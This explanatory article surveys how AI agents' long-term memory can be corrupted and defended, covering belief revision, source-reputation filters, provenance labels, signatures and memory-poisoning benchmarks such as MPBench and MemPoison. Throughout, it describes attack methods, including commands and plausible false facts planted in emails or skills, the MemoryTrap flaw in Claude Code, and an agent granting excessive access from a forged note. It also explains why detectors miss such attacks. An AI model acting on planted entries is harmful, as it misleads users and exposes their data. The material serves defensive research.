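The last two imply that the courier collects at 4. The manager now says that the office closes at 4. This does not contradict the core, so the assistant accepts it and drops the old closing time. It must also drop either the rule about the courier or the 4 o'clock collection, because together they imply that the office closes at 5. The theory ranks beliefs by usefulness, and a general rule usually outranks a single fact, so the assistant keeps the rule, drops the old collection time and works out that the courier now collects at 3.

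If the user then says that paracetamol is safe at any dose, the statement contradicts the core, so the assistant's beliefs don't change. The cleaning rule is accepted because it contradicts nothing. Adding "bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner give off toxic gas" to the core would not block it, since a mixture could be both a stronger cleaner and toxic.

Unlike in the theory, real memories hold separate pieces of text and do not automatically update what follows from them. If the agent had saved "the courier collects at 4" as its own entry, correcting the closing time could leave that entry unchanged. Even direct evidence may correct only part of a memory. In a case from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory recorded that it was in the bathroom with a pot containing an unknown substance, but the agent could see that it was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The next update corrected the room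 but not the pot, and the mistake about the room later came back.

The protected core has to be correct, because screened revision rejects any taught statement that contradicts it, even where the core is wrong. The core suits well-established facts, such as the danger of an overdose. Office hours do not belong there, because the manager could then never change them by telling the assistant. Even a medical core needs another way to be updated, such as a review by a qualified person when the guidance changes.

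### What to do with a contradiction

A system can avoid choosing between two versions by keeping both with their dates. In Zahn and Chana's design, a new entry links to the one it replaces, and the old one moves to an archive. The system can then give both the office's current closing time and last year's. In a test with three versions of 50 facts, this store answered every question about earlier versions. A store that overwrote them answered none, which was certain in advance because it no longer had the information.

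The design also has a write-time filter, which Zahn and Chana call write gating. It gives each entry a weighted score based on the source's reputation, the entry's novelty and the type of source, and archives entries that score too low. With 10 true statements and 40 false ones, the model answered 13.3% of questions correctly without the filter and 100% with it. On Wikipedia facts, with four false statements for each true one, the filter raised accuracy from 85.2% to 98.1%. With eight false statements for each true one, it raised accuracy to 93.6% on the recent research papers and 96.6% on the invented drug data.

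These figures are weak evidence of whether the filter can recognise a falsehood, because its score does not measure truth. In the main test, the true statements came with reputable sources and the false ones with poor sources. Removing the source-type label in the Wikipedia test lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, but the filter could still use reputation. When Zahn and Chana made 5% of the trusted sources wrong, accuracy fell from 98% to 78%, and with 30% wrong it fell to 30%.

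The novelty score also makes corrections less likely to be accepted. It measures how much an entry differs from those already stored, and the manager's correction, "the office closes at 4 on Fridays", differs from the old entry by one digit. The correction would score low on novelty, although the filter could still accept it if the manager has a good reputation.

Keeping a second version can help the model that later reads the memory. When Li and colleagues' model had one false belief to draw on and no true one, it repeated the false belief in 97% to 99% of tests. When it also had a true version, it gave only the false answer in 15% of tests and mentioned both in another 29%. With three or more false beliefs and one true one, it gave only a false answer in 42% of tests.

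Another option is to quarantine the new version and ask the user. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), a test of long-term memory, requires a model to do this when a user's statements contradict each other. For the office, a good question would be "Has the closing time changed, or was 5 o'clock always wrong?" The answer also shows whether the old entry is worth keeping as history. But until the manager replies, the agent will keep booking couriers for an office that may be shut. Some later versions of belief revision similarly let an agent keep a rejected claim aside and accept it if it gains more support.

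The filter can also demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose storing a true statement brings a benefit $B$, storing a false one does harm $H$, and rejecting either has no effect. Storing the statement is worthwhile on average if the probability that it is true, $q$, satisfies

$$q > \frac{H}{B + H}$$

If a wrong closing time would do about as much harm as a right one would do good, the filter only needs to be more than 50% sure that the time is right, and the manager's word is enough evidence for that. If a false claim about doses would do 99 times as much harm as a true one would do good, the filter needs to be more than 99% sure that the claim is true.

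Zahn and Chana suggest reaching that level by combining separate checks. By their formula, three checks that each give 90% confidence give a combined confidence of $1 - 0.1^3$, or 99.9%. This holds only if the checks fail independently. If all three rely on the same mistaken web page, the second and third add no confidence.

The filter also has to estimate the harm from the statement itself. That is easy for a claim about doses, but the filter could require too little evidence for the cleaning rule.

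## Can a filter judge the teacher as well as the statement?

A filter can also consider who is teaching, because someone who has taught the system many false things will probably teach it more. The best-known case of malicious teaching is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it and soon began posting offensive messages. According to PCWorld, Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" within 24 hours of the launch, and admitted that the company had overlooked this kind of abuse. He did not explain how the attack worked, but many people believed that Tay learned phrases that users had asked it to repeat. Researchers at Meta later cited Tay when they studied how a chatbot could learn from the public without learning from malicious users.

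### Helpers and trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) built a test called SafetyMix, in which a small language model learns to tell safe chat messages from unsafe ones using labels from simulated users. They gave each simulated user about ten messages that paid workers had already labelled, then corrupted some users' labels. They trained the model on 200 messages and tested it on 1,000 others. The overall error rate is the average of the error rates on safe and unsafe messages, so a model that called everything safe would have an error rate of 50%.

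Each test mixed equal numbers of honest users, called helpers, and one kind of troll. Helpers label every message correctly. Ordinary trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time. Master trolls mislabel hard-to-judge messages, such as unsafe text with no swear words, at the same rate. Lazy trolls choose 80% of their labels at random. One other kind marks every message safe, and another marks every message unsafe. Gaslight trolls submit only unsafe, hard-to-judge messages and mark them all safe.

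The filter isn't given a list of trolls, so it looks for labels that don't fit the rest of the data. It splits the training data into parts and, for each part, trains a model on the others and uses it to predict that part's labels. Per-example removal drops each example whose label disagrees with the prediction. Per-user removal drops everything from any user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often. A combined method drops everything from the users whose labels disagree most often, then drops the suspect examples from everyone else.

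Ju and colleagues also tried a score that weighs an example's own trustworthiness against that of the user's other examples:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g(U(x)\setminus x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the user's label, and $g$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other examples. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, where only the other examples count, to 1, where only this example counts. The filter removes any example that scores below a threshold.

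Suppose a user marks a message safe and the model gives that label a probability of 0.6. The user's other examples average 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the score is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.45$, so a threshold of 0.5 removes the example. If the same message came from a user whose other examples averaged 0.9, it would score 0.75 and stay.

The table gives the model's error rates after each kind of filtering. "Perfect removal" means that the filter knew which data came from trolls.

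| Users in the mix | No filter | Per-example | Per-user | User and example | Weighted score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Ordinary trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
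| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Ordinary trolls raised the error rate from 4% to 31%. Checking examples individually lowered it to 19%, and checking users as well lowered it to 12%. Per-user removal alone did worse because it also discards the one message in five that an ordinary troll labels correctly.

No removal method worked against gaslight trolls. Every method raised the error rate, from 21% with no filter to at least 28%. The trolls' messages contain few obvious signs of danger, and the training data has no correctly labelled examples of similar messages, so a model trained on it tends to classify them as safe, as the trolls do. Per-example removal caught only 12% of the bad examples, and 71% of what it removed was good. Poor detection doesn't fully explain the failure, because per-user removal caught 63% of the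 bad examples without removing any good ones, yet had the highest error rate of all. Ju and colleagues suspect that the one-sided data is part of the cause, but do not have a full explanation.

### Real users of BlenderBot 3

Simulated trolls are simpler than real ones. Meta collected data on real users through BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. The chatbot could search the internet and keep a long-term memory, and users could like or dislike its replies. For *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), paid workers rated a sample of the conversations. They judged 31% of the users' messages to be bad, and 42% of those bad messages to be rude or inappropriate. People who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another, a pattern that user-based filters rely on.

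Ju and colleagues tested their weighted score on 527 messages from these conversations. It detected bad messages better than a filter that checked each message alone. But this test used a ready-made safety classifier to judge what people wrote, so it does not show whether the method can find false labels from real users.

Filtering out bad teachers helped only a little when Meta used people's feedback for training. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to predict whether people would rate a reply as good. With about 94,000 likes and dislikes from the public, it was right 80.7% of the time. Removing users who often disagreed with the model's predictions raised this to 82.0%. Training instead on about 23,000 ratings from paid workers gave 88.8%, a much larger improvement than filtering.

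Rejecting feedback from hostile users would also have discarded useful information. About 30% of users had hostile conversations with the bot, but much of their feedback was genuine. Of the replies that hostile users marked off topic, paid workers rated 35.6% as good, compared with 38.8% for other users, so the hostile users' complaints were about as accurate.

### When most of the teachers are trolls

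All of these filters assume that honest users mostly agree and that they outnumber the trolls, or at least match them. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, dropped that assumption by having several users label each message, five from a pool of 50 in the simulations. A statistical method called latent class analysis then sorted the messages into two groups and estimated how each user tended to label each group.

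This method can learn from a troll who is consistently wrong. If someone calls nearly every safe message unsafe and nearly every unsafe message safe, the software can reverse their labels. When 90% of users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels, the method still recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always beat a majority vote. When 90% of users were trolls who labelled at random, the method was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than the vote, because random labels hold no information about the correct ones.

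The software still has to decide which group is safe. Ilagan assumes it is the larger group, which is reasonable for a decent chatbot's replies but would fail on a batch of mostly unsafe messages. Ilagan also did not compare the method directly with the SafetyMix filters.

This method would be hard to apply to taught knowledge because it needs several people to judge the same statement. The manager may be the only person who tells the assistant when the office closes. Reversing a lie also works only when there are two possible answers. If a troll says that the office closes at 5, the software can infer at most that it doesn't close then.

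### What changed with memory

SafetyMix and BlenderBot 3 dealt with training, where thousands of lessons are combined into one set of weights. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that feedback from ordinary users could still change a trained model's behaviour for everyone, even when mixed with other users' honest feedback.

With memory, a filter can record where each entry came from, so an administrator who later discovers a bad source can delete everything it taught. The filter also doesn't need to compare many users. But a memory may hold only one statement on a subject, so a single mistake is enough to mislead the system.

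### Provenance labels

A provenance label records an entry's source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that every write to memory include the source type, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, any rewriting, a confidence level and an update history. It also recommends keeping raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revisions separate. For the office's closing time, the label would show whether the manager stated it or the assistant guessed it from a calendar. Lin and colleagues add that even when a source is authenticated, the system should check whether it has permission to write the entry.

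A filter can apply a strict rule based on these labels. In Li and colleagues' tests, later answers repeated false claims in 6% to 9% of tests when the rule required an authoritative source, compared with 22% to 47% under other rules that still let in enough information to answer questions. This protection disappears if the label is wrong, as the earlier test with the false "official register" showed.

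A softer approach lets the label affect an entry's ranking when the system retrieves it. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this in Aegis, an open-source memory system. Aegis adds up an entry's similarity to the question and the trust level of the channel it arrived through, along with some smaller terms. Statements from the user have a trust level of 0.7, and text from web pages or tools has a trust level of 0. If the other terms are equal, the user's entry ranks above the web page's as long as

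$$\Delta_{\text{sim}} < \frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{sim}}$ is how much more similar the web page's entry is to the question, and $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the weights on trust and similarity. With the default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the limit is 0.175. Karunanidhi added false statements worded like the expected questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32, well above the limit. The default weights therefore barely helped. Accuracy was 85.0% before the attack, 30.0% after it with no defence, and 31.7% after it with the default weights.

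Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 moved the limit to 0.544 and raised accuracy to 47.5%. But in a test with no false statements, where the evidence for the right answers was labeled untrusted, the same setting cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%. In almost all of these cases, the model said it didn't know. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved entries that can come from untrusted channels, so that these entries don't crowd out other evidence but aren't excluded completely. Nobody has tested this in Aegis yet.

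Showing the label to the model may not help. When Kwon gave an agent a false note about a colleague's access rights, the agent granted excessive access just as often whether the note had no source, a named source or a forged official one. It responded to how confidently the note was worded. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) similarly found that claiming an official source for an outdated note made little difference to how much models relied on it. Software outside the model therefore needs to enforce the label, for example by blocking a payment prompted by something an assistant read on a web page.

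### Keeping score of each source

A label records who taught something, and a reliability score adds how often that source has been right. One overall score would be misleading, because an office manager can be an expert on opening hours and know nothing about medicine. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, keep a record that depends on the topic. Their sources are AI agents that answer questions, but the same calculation could apply to people. Each source has a table of numbers $M$, which starts at zero and changes after each answer:

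$$M \leftarrow \gamma M + \eta\, c\,\phi\phi^\top, \qquad s = \phi^\top M \phi$$

The vector $\phi$ has length 1 and represents the topic of the question. $c$ is +1 if the source was right and −1 if it was wrong. The constant $\gamma$ gradually reduces the weight of old results, $\eta$ sets how much each new result counts, and $s$ is the source's score for the question.

If $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, and the manager is right about office hours three times in a row, their score on that topic rises to 0.1, 0.19 and then 0.271. A mistake would then cut it to about 0.14. If the vector for medicine is at right angles to the one for office hours, the manager's score on medicine stays at zero.

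Σ-Mem also records which sources tend to be right or wrong together, so that it does not treat agreement between two agents with the same weakness as independent support. In a test where the most reliable agent changed, the method raised a small model's accuracy at choosing between agents from 46.2% to 71.1%.

Feng and colleagues' system depends on checking afterwards whether each source was right. This works for claims about office hours but not drug doses, and the same is true of testing a lesson by trying it on a task.

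### What a signature proves

Labels and scores are useless if someone can forge them, and a digital signature makes forgery much harder. The writer's software uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes even one character, the check fails. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs the entry's text together with its writer, time, trust level and the earlier entries it drew on. It also keeps a log that exposes later tampering.

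A valid signature shows that someone with the key wrote the entry and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show whether the entry is true. If the manager signs "the office closes at 5 on Fridays" and the office closes at 4, the entry is wrong even though its signature is valid.

Signatures also fail when an agent copies a bad claim into its own notes. The agent may read an untrusted web page, summarise it and sign the summary with its own key. The signature is genuine, but it hides the content's untrusted source. In Ouyang and Hou's simulations, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of memory poisoning, but not this one.

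MemLineage estimates how strongly each new memory entry depends on earlier ones. If strong links lead back to an outside source, the agent can still recall the entry but cannot use it to justify a sensitive action, such as a bank transfer. This stopped all three kinds of attack in simulations that did not use a real model. In six banking tasks with a real model that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, attacks succeeded six times with signatures alone and never with MemLineage. The protection depends on recognising every link, which gets harder as the agent repeatedly rewrites the same information.

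*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes signed memory entries that trace back to the user's original request and the tool that produced the content. The system could then quarantine an entry if part of that trace was missing or if someone had compromised the session it came from. Other designs sign records of events. The receipts in Proof-of-Execution Memory, for example, show that a check took place.

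### New users and shared accounts

A new user has no record to judge. If the filter treats newcomers as untrusted, it may ignore a new office manager who knows the correct hours, much as Aegis ignored true evidence from untrusted channels. If it trusts them, a troll can escape a bad record by opening another account. SafetyMix did not test this, because every simulated user had several examples and kept the same identity. Here too, a sensible compromise is to demand more evidence where a mistake would do more harm, so the filter could quarantine only a newcomer's riskier claims.

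Shared accounts mix several people's records. Suppose a parent and a teenager use the same login, and the teenager has been teaching the assistant nonsense. The parent then teaches it something true, which the model rates at 0.8. If the account's other examples average 0.15, the SafetyMix score with $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0.475, and a threshold of 0.5 removes the parent's statement. A signature would not distinguish the two people, because both use the account's key. Separate profiles would help if each person used their own.

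When several people or agents share a memory, one teacher's mistake can reach all of them. Even a preference that is harmless for one user can spoil another's work. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend checking an entry again when it moves from private to shared memory. For example, a manager may have permission to tell their own assistant how to approve expenses, but not everyone else's.

Shared memory also makes a claim look better supported than it is. Li and colleagues compared teams of Claude agents that could read the shared memory with teams that could only write to it. The write-only teams made about three-quarters fewer statements, but the number of false entries barely changed, from 28 to 27. Most of what the agents with read access added repeated what was already there. A filter that raised a source's score each time another source repeated its claim would therefore treat copied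 claims as independent support.

### Honest users who are wrong

SafetyMix divides people into helpers, who never make mistakes, and trolls. Most real teachers are neither, and an honest user's good record can make the filter less safe when that user is wrong.

Suppose such a user labels the claim "paracetamol is safe at any dose" as safe. The model gives that label a probability of only 0.1, but the user's other examples average 0.95. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the claim scores $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.525$ and passes a threshold of 0.5, because the user's high average outweighs the model's low probability for this claim.

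Scoring teachers separately by topic reduces this problem, since being right about office hours earns no credit on medicine, but even doctors and pharmacists still make mistakes about medicine. A safer filter lets a good reputation settle doubts about harmless facts but never lets it cancel a warning that someone could get hurt.

That policy does not help with the lesson about mixing two cleaning products. The person teaching it is honest and has a good record with household tips, and the model may not give any warning for that person's reputation to override.

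## Why do plausible false statements get through?

When the teacher's record doesn't show whether a statement can be trusted, a filter has to judge the statement itself. Some harmful statements have signs of manipulation. For example, a document may contain an order for the assistant to save something, or may repeat one claim far more often than its subject needs. A plausible falsehood has no such signs, because it reads like an ordinary fact, company policy or record of past work.

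A wrong closing time for the office looks just like the right one. If a detector can't tell true statements from false ones, its true positive rate will equal its false positive rate. To catch 40% of the falsehoods, it would also have to block 40% of the true statements.

### Stored, then acted on

Dash and colleagues' test set, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 benign ones. In each attack case, OpenClaw or Hermes does an everyday task, such as dealing with an email, and the task material contains a planted statement.

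The researchers measured two things. After the task, a model judge checked whether the agent had stored the statement, in the same words or others. Then, in a new session, the user asked about a related subject, and the judge checked whether the entry had influenced what the agent said or did. The second rate covers only cases where the agent had stored the statement, so the chance that an attack works from start to finish is the product of the two:

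$$P(\text{takes effect}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{influences later behaviour} \mid \text{stored})$$

The table shows both rates for the six kinds of attack. OpenClaw has no result for saved procedures because it does not turn finished tasks into procedures by itself.

| Kind of attack | Type | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later influence, if stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: later influence, if stored |
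|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Visible | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Delayed command | Visible | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repeated claim | Visible | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | Plausible | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False record of a past task | Plausible | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Harmful step in a saved procedure | Plausible | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% |
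| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

For plausible false facts, multiplying the two rates gives about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes, so such statements were more than 50 times as likely to take effect on Hermes as on OpenClaw.

Hermes stored direct commands less often than any kind of plausible attack, and OpenClaw stored false records more often than direct commands. The model may have learned to reject obvious commands from strangers, though the researchers did not test this.

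### Why Hermes stored so much more

Both agents used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with default settings, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. Dash and colleagues attribute it partly to Hermes's standing instructions, which lead it to save information more often. This matters most for plausible facts, because they contain no command to save anything and enter memory only if the agent decides they are worth keeping.

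Hermes also has room for only 2,200 characters of notes, according to *Persistent Memory*, Nous Research's documentation for the agent. Dash and colleagues found that attacks could easily trigger the step in which Hermes condenses its memory. Repetition makes a claim look important during this step, which helps explain why Hermes stored 85% of the repeated claims.

The difference in later influence has a similar cause. Hermes always has its notes loaded, while Dash and colleagues report that OpenClaw has to search for its notes. However, OpenClaw's *Memory Overview* describes an agent that loads its long-term memory at the start of each direct-message session, along with notes from that day and the day before. If the tested version also did this, the need to search cannot fully explain OpenClaw's lower rate.

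Stricter rules for saving would also make Hermes less likely to save details that people want an assistant to remember, such as the manager's passing remark about Friday closing times.

### Four detectors

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors built by other researchers. PIGuard and CommandSans use small classifiers, DataFilter uses an 8-billion-parameter language model, and PromptArmor prompts a 70-billion-parameter model to look for injections. Dash and colleagues then retrained or adapted three of the four to detect memory poisoning.

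| Detector | All attacks caught | Visible attacks caught | Plausible attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
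| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |

PromptArmor did best, but it caught plausible attacks only half as often as visible ones. DataFilter did worse than chance on plausible attacks, flagging benign inputs more than twice as often.

Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining did not meaningfully improve the filters and that the weakness is structural, because plausible attacks look like legitimate content. The overall rates give this some support. After retraining, PIGuard caught about nine percentage points more attacks but raised more false alarms, and PromptArmor got slightly worse.

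Retraining gave more encouraging results on plausible attacks. PIGuard's detection rate rose from 18% to 47%, and CommandSans's rose from 28% to 43% while its false positive rate fell from 45% to under 9%. So at least part of the detectors' original weakness came from having learned to look for commands.

### Is the weakness structural?

PromptArmor flagged 42.5% of the plausible attacks and 1% of the benign inputs, so something in the text distinguished the attacks from legitimate content.

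A retrained detector may have relied on the subject matter of the attacks. Every attack in MPBench has a harmful goal, such as stealing passwords or getting around a security check, and even a calmly worded statement may have to mention the password or the check. A false closing time contains far fewer such clues than a false policy about passwords. The detector may also have relied on style, because a language model wrote the test cases from templates that a detector could learn to recognise. A harder test would pair each false statement with a true one on the same subject.

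The study also tested only one model, so its storage and influence rates are uncertain, since another model might save more or less. This matters much less for the detectors, which inspect the text and do not depend on the agent's model. For email, chat and web tasks, the researchers simulated delivery by putting the planted text straight into the model's input, labelled as untrusted outside data. The label could have made the agents more careful than they would be in real use. However, this setup also ensured that the agents received the text, whereas an attacker cannot normally be sure that an agent will read it.

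The detectors were probably tested on a small sample rather than the whole benchmark, since most of the percentages fit a sample of 180 visible attacks, 120 plausible ones and 300 benign inputs. With 120 attacks, PromptArmor's 42.5% is uncertain by about nine points in either direction, though PIGuard's gain of 28 points is too large to be chance. A false positive rate of 1% would mean that three benign inputs were flagged, which is too few to reliably predict false alarms in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. Each case also plants only one harmful lesson, so MPBench cannot show whether several harmless-looking entries do damage together.

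### Asking about source and harm

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested visible and plausible versions of the same attacks. They sent emails and calendar invitations to five memory agents, each running on four models, in 16 scenarios. The visible version of each message gave orders, and the plausible version described something false or made a polite request. On average, the agents stored about 98% of the attacks, and about 60% changed what the agent did later. The storage rate was high partly because these agents save almost everything they process.

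DataFilter caught none of the messages. PromptArmor, this time using GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of the messages that gave orders but only 6% of the others. This gap is much wider than in MPBench and suggests that a model asked to look for prompt injection mostly reacts to an authoritative tone.

The same model did far better when Torres and colleagues asked it different questions. In the strictest version of their filter, AM-Sentry, a model judge gives each candidate entry seven scores from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning safer or more useful. The filter rejects any entry that scores below 0.6 for freedom from harm. It combines the other six scores like this:

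$$F = 0.6\left(\frac{s_{\text{sensitivity}} + s_{\text{source}}}{2}\right) + 0.4\left(\frac{s_{\text{consistency}} + s_{\text{informative}} + s_{\text{verifiable}} + s_{\text{useful}}}{4}\right)$$

An entry with an $F$ of at least 0.4 goes to a second model judge, which checks for signs that the entry manipulated the first.

The strict filter let in an average of 15% of the plausible attacks when GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash were the judges. A simpler version, which asked only whether an entry would be useful, let in about 97% with GPT-5.4-mini. The strict filter depends on a capable judge, and it let in 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a read-time check cut the share of attacks that took effect to below 12% on the three stronger models and to 20% on Llama. With the strict filter, the agents answered questions about their work slightly less accurately.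 Torres and colleagues did not test the filter against attackers who knew how it worked.

These results suggest that a filter can stop plausible attacks. But AM-Sentry probably stops them by recognising a risky request or an untrusted source, rather than a falsehood. Suppose the manager gives the wrong closing time, and the judge gives full marks for everything except whether the claim can be verified, which scores 0. Then $F = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.9$, and the entry passes easily. If the same claim came from a stranger's email and scored 0 for its source, $F$ would still be 0.6.

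The claim that paracetamol is safe at any dose could pass as well. AM-Sentry's harm score mainly covers redirected messages, unauthorised actions and leaked information, so a judge might not count an injury to the user. The filter would need a separate question about physical harm.

### MemoryTrap

MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code, involved the same kind of plausible statement in a real product. According to Cisco, the version they tested loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the model's standing instructions. The model therefore gave those lines much more authority than ordinary text.

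The researchers changed these files through software that the user had agreed to install. The new entries presented bad security practices as requirements of the user's project. When the researchers asked where to keep a secret key, the agent recommended putting it in a source file that goes into the project's saved history, and gave no warning.

A write-time filter inside the agent would have missed this, because the installed software changed the files directly. Only a check on the files, or on what the agent loaded from them, could have caught it.

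Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the standing instructions, which Cisco considers a significant reduction in the risk. The fix gives a false entry less authority but doesn't check whether the entry is true. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the machine's user, and any program running under the user's account, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install.

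Cisco researcher Idan Habler argues that companies often assume information is accurate because it persists in an AI system's memory. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Habler recommends giving entries expiry dates and recording where they came from. An expiry date would at least limit how long an undetected falsehood could do harm.

### Do criminals use these methods yet?

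There is little public evidence that plausible false statements get through in real use. The best evidence of real use is still the 50 promotional prompts that Microsoft found, all of which came from legitimate businesses. These were easy to spot because each one told the assistant to remember something or to trust a source in future. Free tools for adding such prompts to a website already exist, so a criminal would not need much skill to copy the method.

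Add-ons for OpenClaw show that criminals currently prefer stealing data to planting false memories. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes an audit in which the company Koi Security found 341 malicious add-ons among 2,857. Of these, 335 tried to trick people into installing a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs. Stolen data is useful to criminals immediately, while a false memory is useful only when the agent happens to act on it.

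One add-on did come close to memory poisoning. According to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), the add-on's installer wrote text into files that OpenClaw loads every time it runs, and the text could remain after the user deleted the add-on. The add-on was presented as a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread between agents, and VirusTotal does not report that it hurt anyone. But a criminal could use the same method to plant a false policy.

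Plausible falsehoods may also be more common than these cases suggest, because they are harder to find. Microsoft recommends that security teams search links to AI assistants for words such as "remember" and "trusted", but these searches would miss a false fact that contains none of those words. A victim who gets bad advice weeks later may assume it is an ordinary AI mistake and never check the assistant's memory.

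## How can entries that each pass the filter cause harm together or later?

Most write-time filters judge one entry at a time, so they can miss harm that depends on something outside the entry. Suppose a user who looks after their father tells an assistant, "Dad takes two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day." That is 4 grams a day, the maximum for an adult according to Healthdirect. A week later the user adds, "Dad has a cold-and-flu sachet in the morning and another at bedtime." Both statements are true, they don't contradict each other, and each routine is safe alone. But each sachet contains a gram of paracetamol, as some brands do. When the user asks for a timetable of their father's medicines, the assistant retrieves both entries and writes a timetable that adds up to 6 grams of paracetamol a day.

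Other entries are harmless until the situation changes. For example, a parent tells the assistant that the usual after-school snack is peanut butter on toast, which is true and safe for that family. Two months later, the parent asks the assistant to plan snacks for visiting friends, one of whom has a nut allergy. The filter checked the entry before there was a guest list to compare it with.

### Single, combined and delayed harm

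Gao and colleagues built the MemPoison benchmark to measure how often filters miss three kinds of harm. Its 1,227 cases are all deliberate attacks, and people checked each one. In 353 cases, one entry is harmful by itself. In 253, several plausible entries do harm only when the agent retrieves them together, and in 621, an entry does harm only if a particular situation arises later. Each case includes an ordinary history, the planted entries, and a later request that has one correct answer and one corrupted answer.

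The researchers ran the cases on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and repeated each test five times. They used three memory designs, which stored whole passages, separate facts, or notes with summaries. The agent retrieved three entries for each request. Without a defence, it gave the corrupted answer in 67.9% of tests with whole passages, 63.1% with notes and 56.6% with separate facts. Splitting a passage into facts can separate the parts of a planted entry, so retrieval may return only some of them.

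The table shows how often the agent gave the corrupted answer under some of the defences they tried.

| Defence | One harmful entry | Combined entries | Delayed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
| Novelty filter | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% |
| Memory sanitisation | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% |
| Write-time consistency check | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
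| Model judge | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Combined defences | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

The consistency check looks for new entries that overwrite or contradict trusted ones. The combined defences use that check, the novelty filter and the lower ranking, so they act when entries are retrieved as well as when they are written. A control that rejected every new entry still produced corrupted answers 3.7% of the time, which suggests that 3.94% is about as low as this measure can go.

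Ranking less trusted sources lower cut the harm from combined entries by two-thirds, because a combination fails if any entry it needs drops out of the top three. It had almost no effect on harm from single or delayed entries.

A program scored the answers by comparing their words with the correct and corrupted versions, and two people labelled a sample of 800. Among the answers on which both people agreed, the program correctly counted 193 as corrupted, but it also counted 63 that they considered mixed or borderline. The rates in the table are therefore probably somewhat too high, although this should matter less when comparing defences.

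### Finding the cause by removing entries

To find out which entries caused a corrupted answer, Gao and colleagues removed entries from the retrieved set and ran the same request again. Let $s(M)$ be a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer matches the harmful one when the model has the retrieved entries $M$. The effect of entry $i$ is the amount by which the score falls without it:

$$\Delta_i = s(M) - s(M \setminus \{i\})$$

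The joint effect of two entries is the fall when both are missing:

$$\Delta_{ij} = s(M) - s(M \setminus \{i,j\})$$

The interaction term adds the two single effects and subtracts the joint effect:

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

In the father's timetable, the overdose requires both entries. Suppose the answer scores 1 if the daily dose exceeds 4 grams and 0 if it doesn't. The dose is 2 grams without the tablets and 4 grams without the sachets, so removing either entry changes the score from 1 to 0.

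Memory might instead hold the false claim that paracetamol is safe at any dose, saved twice in different words. Either copy is enough to produce dangerous advice, so removing only one does not prevent it.

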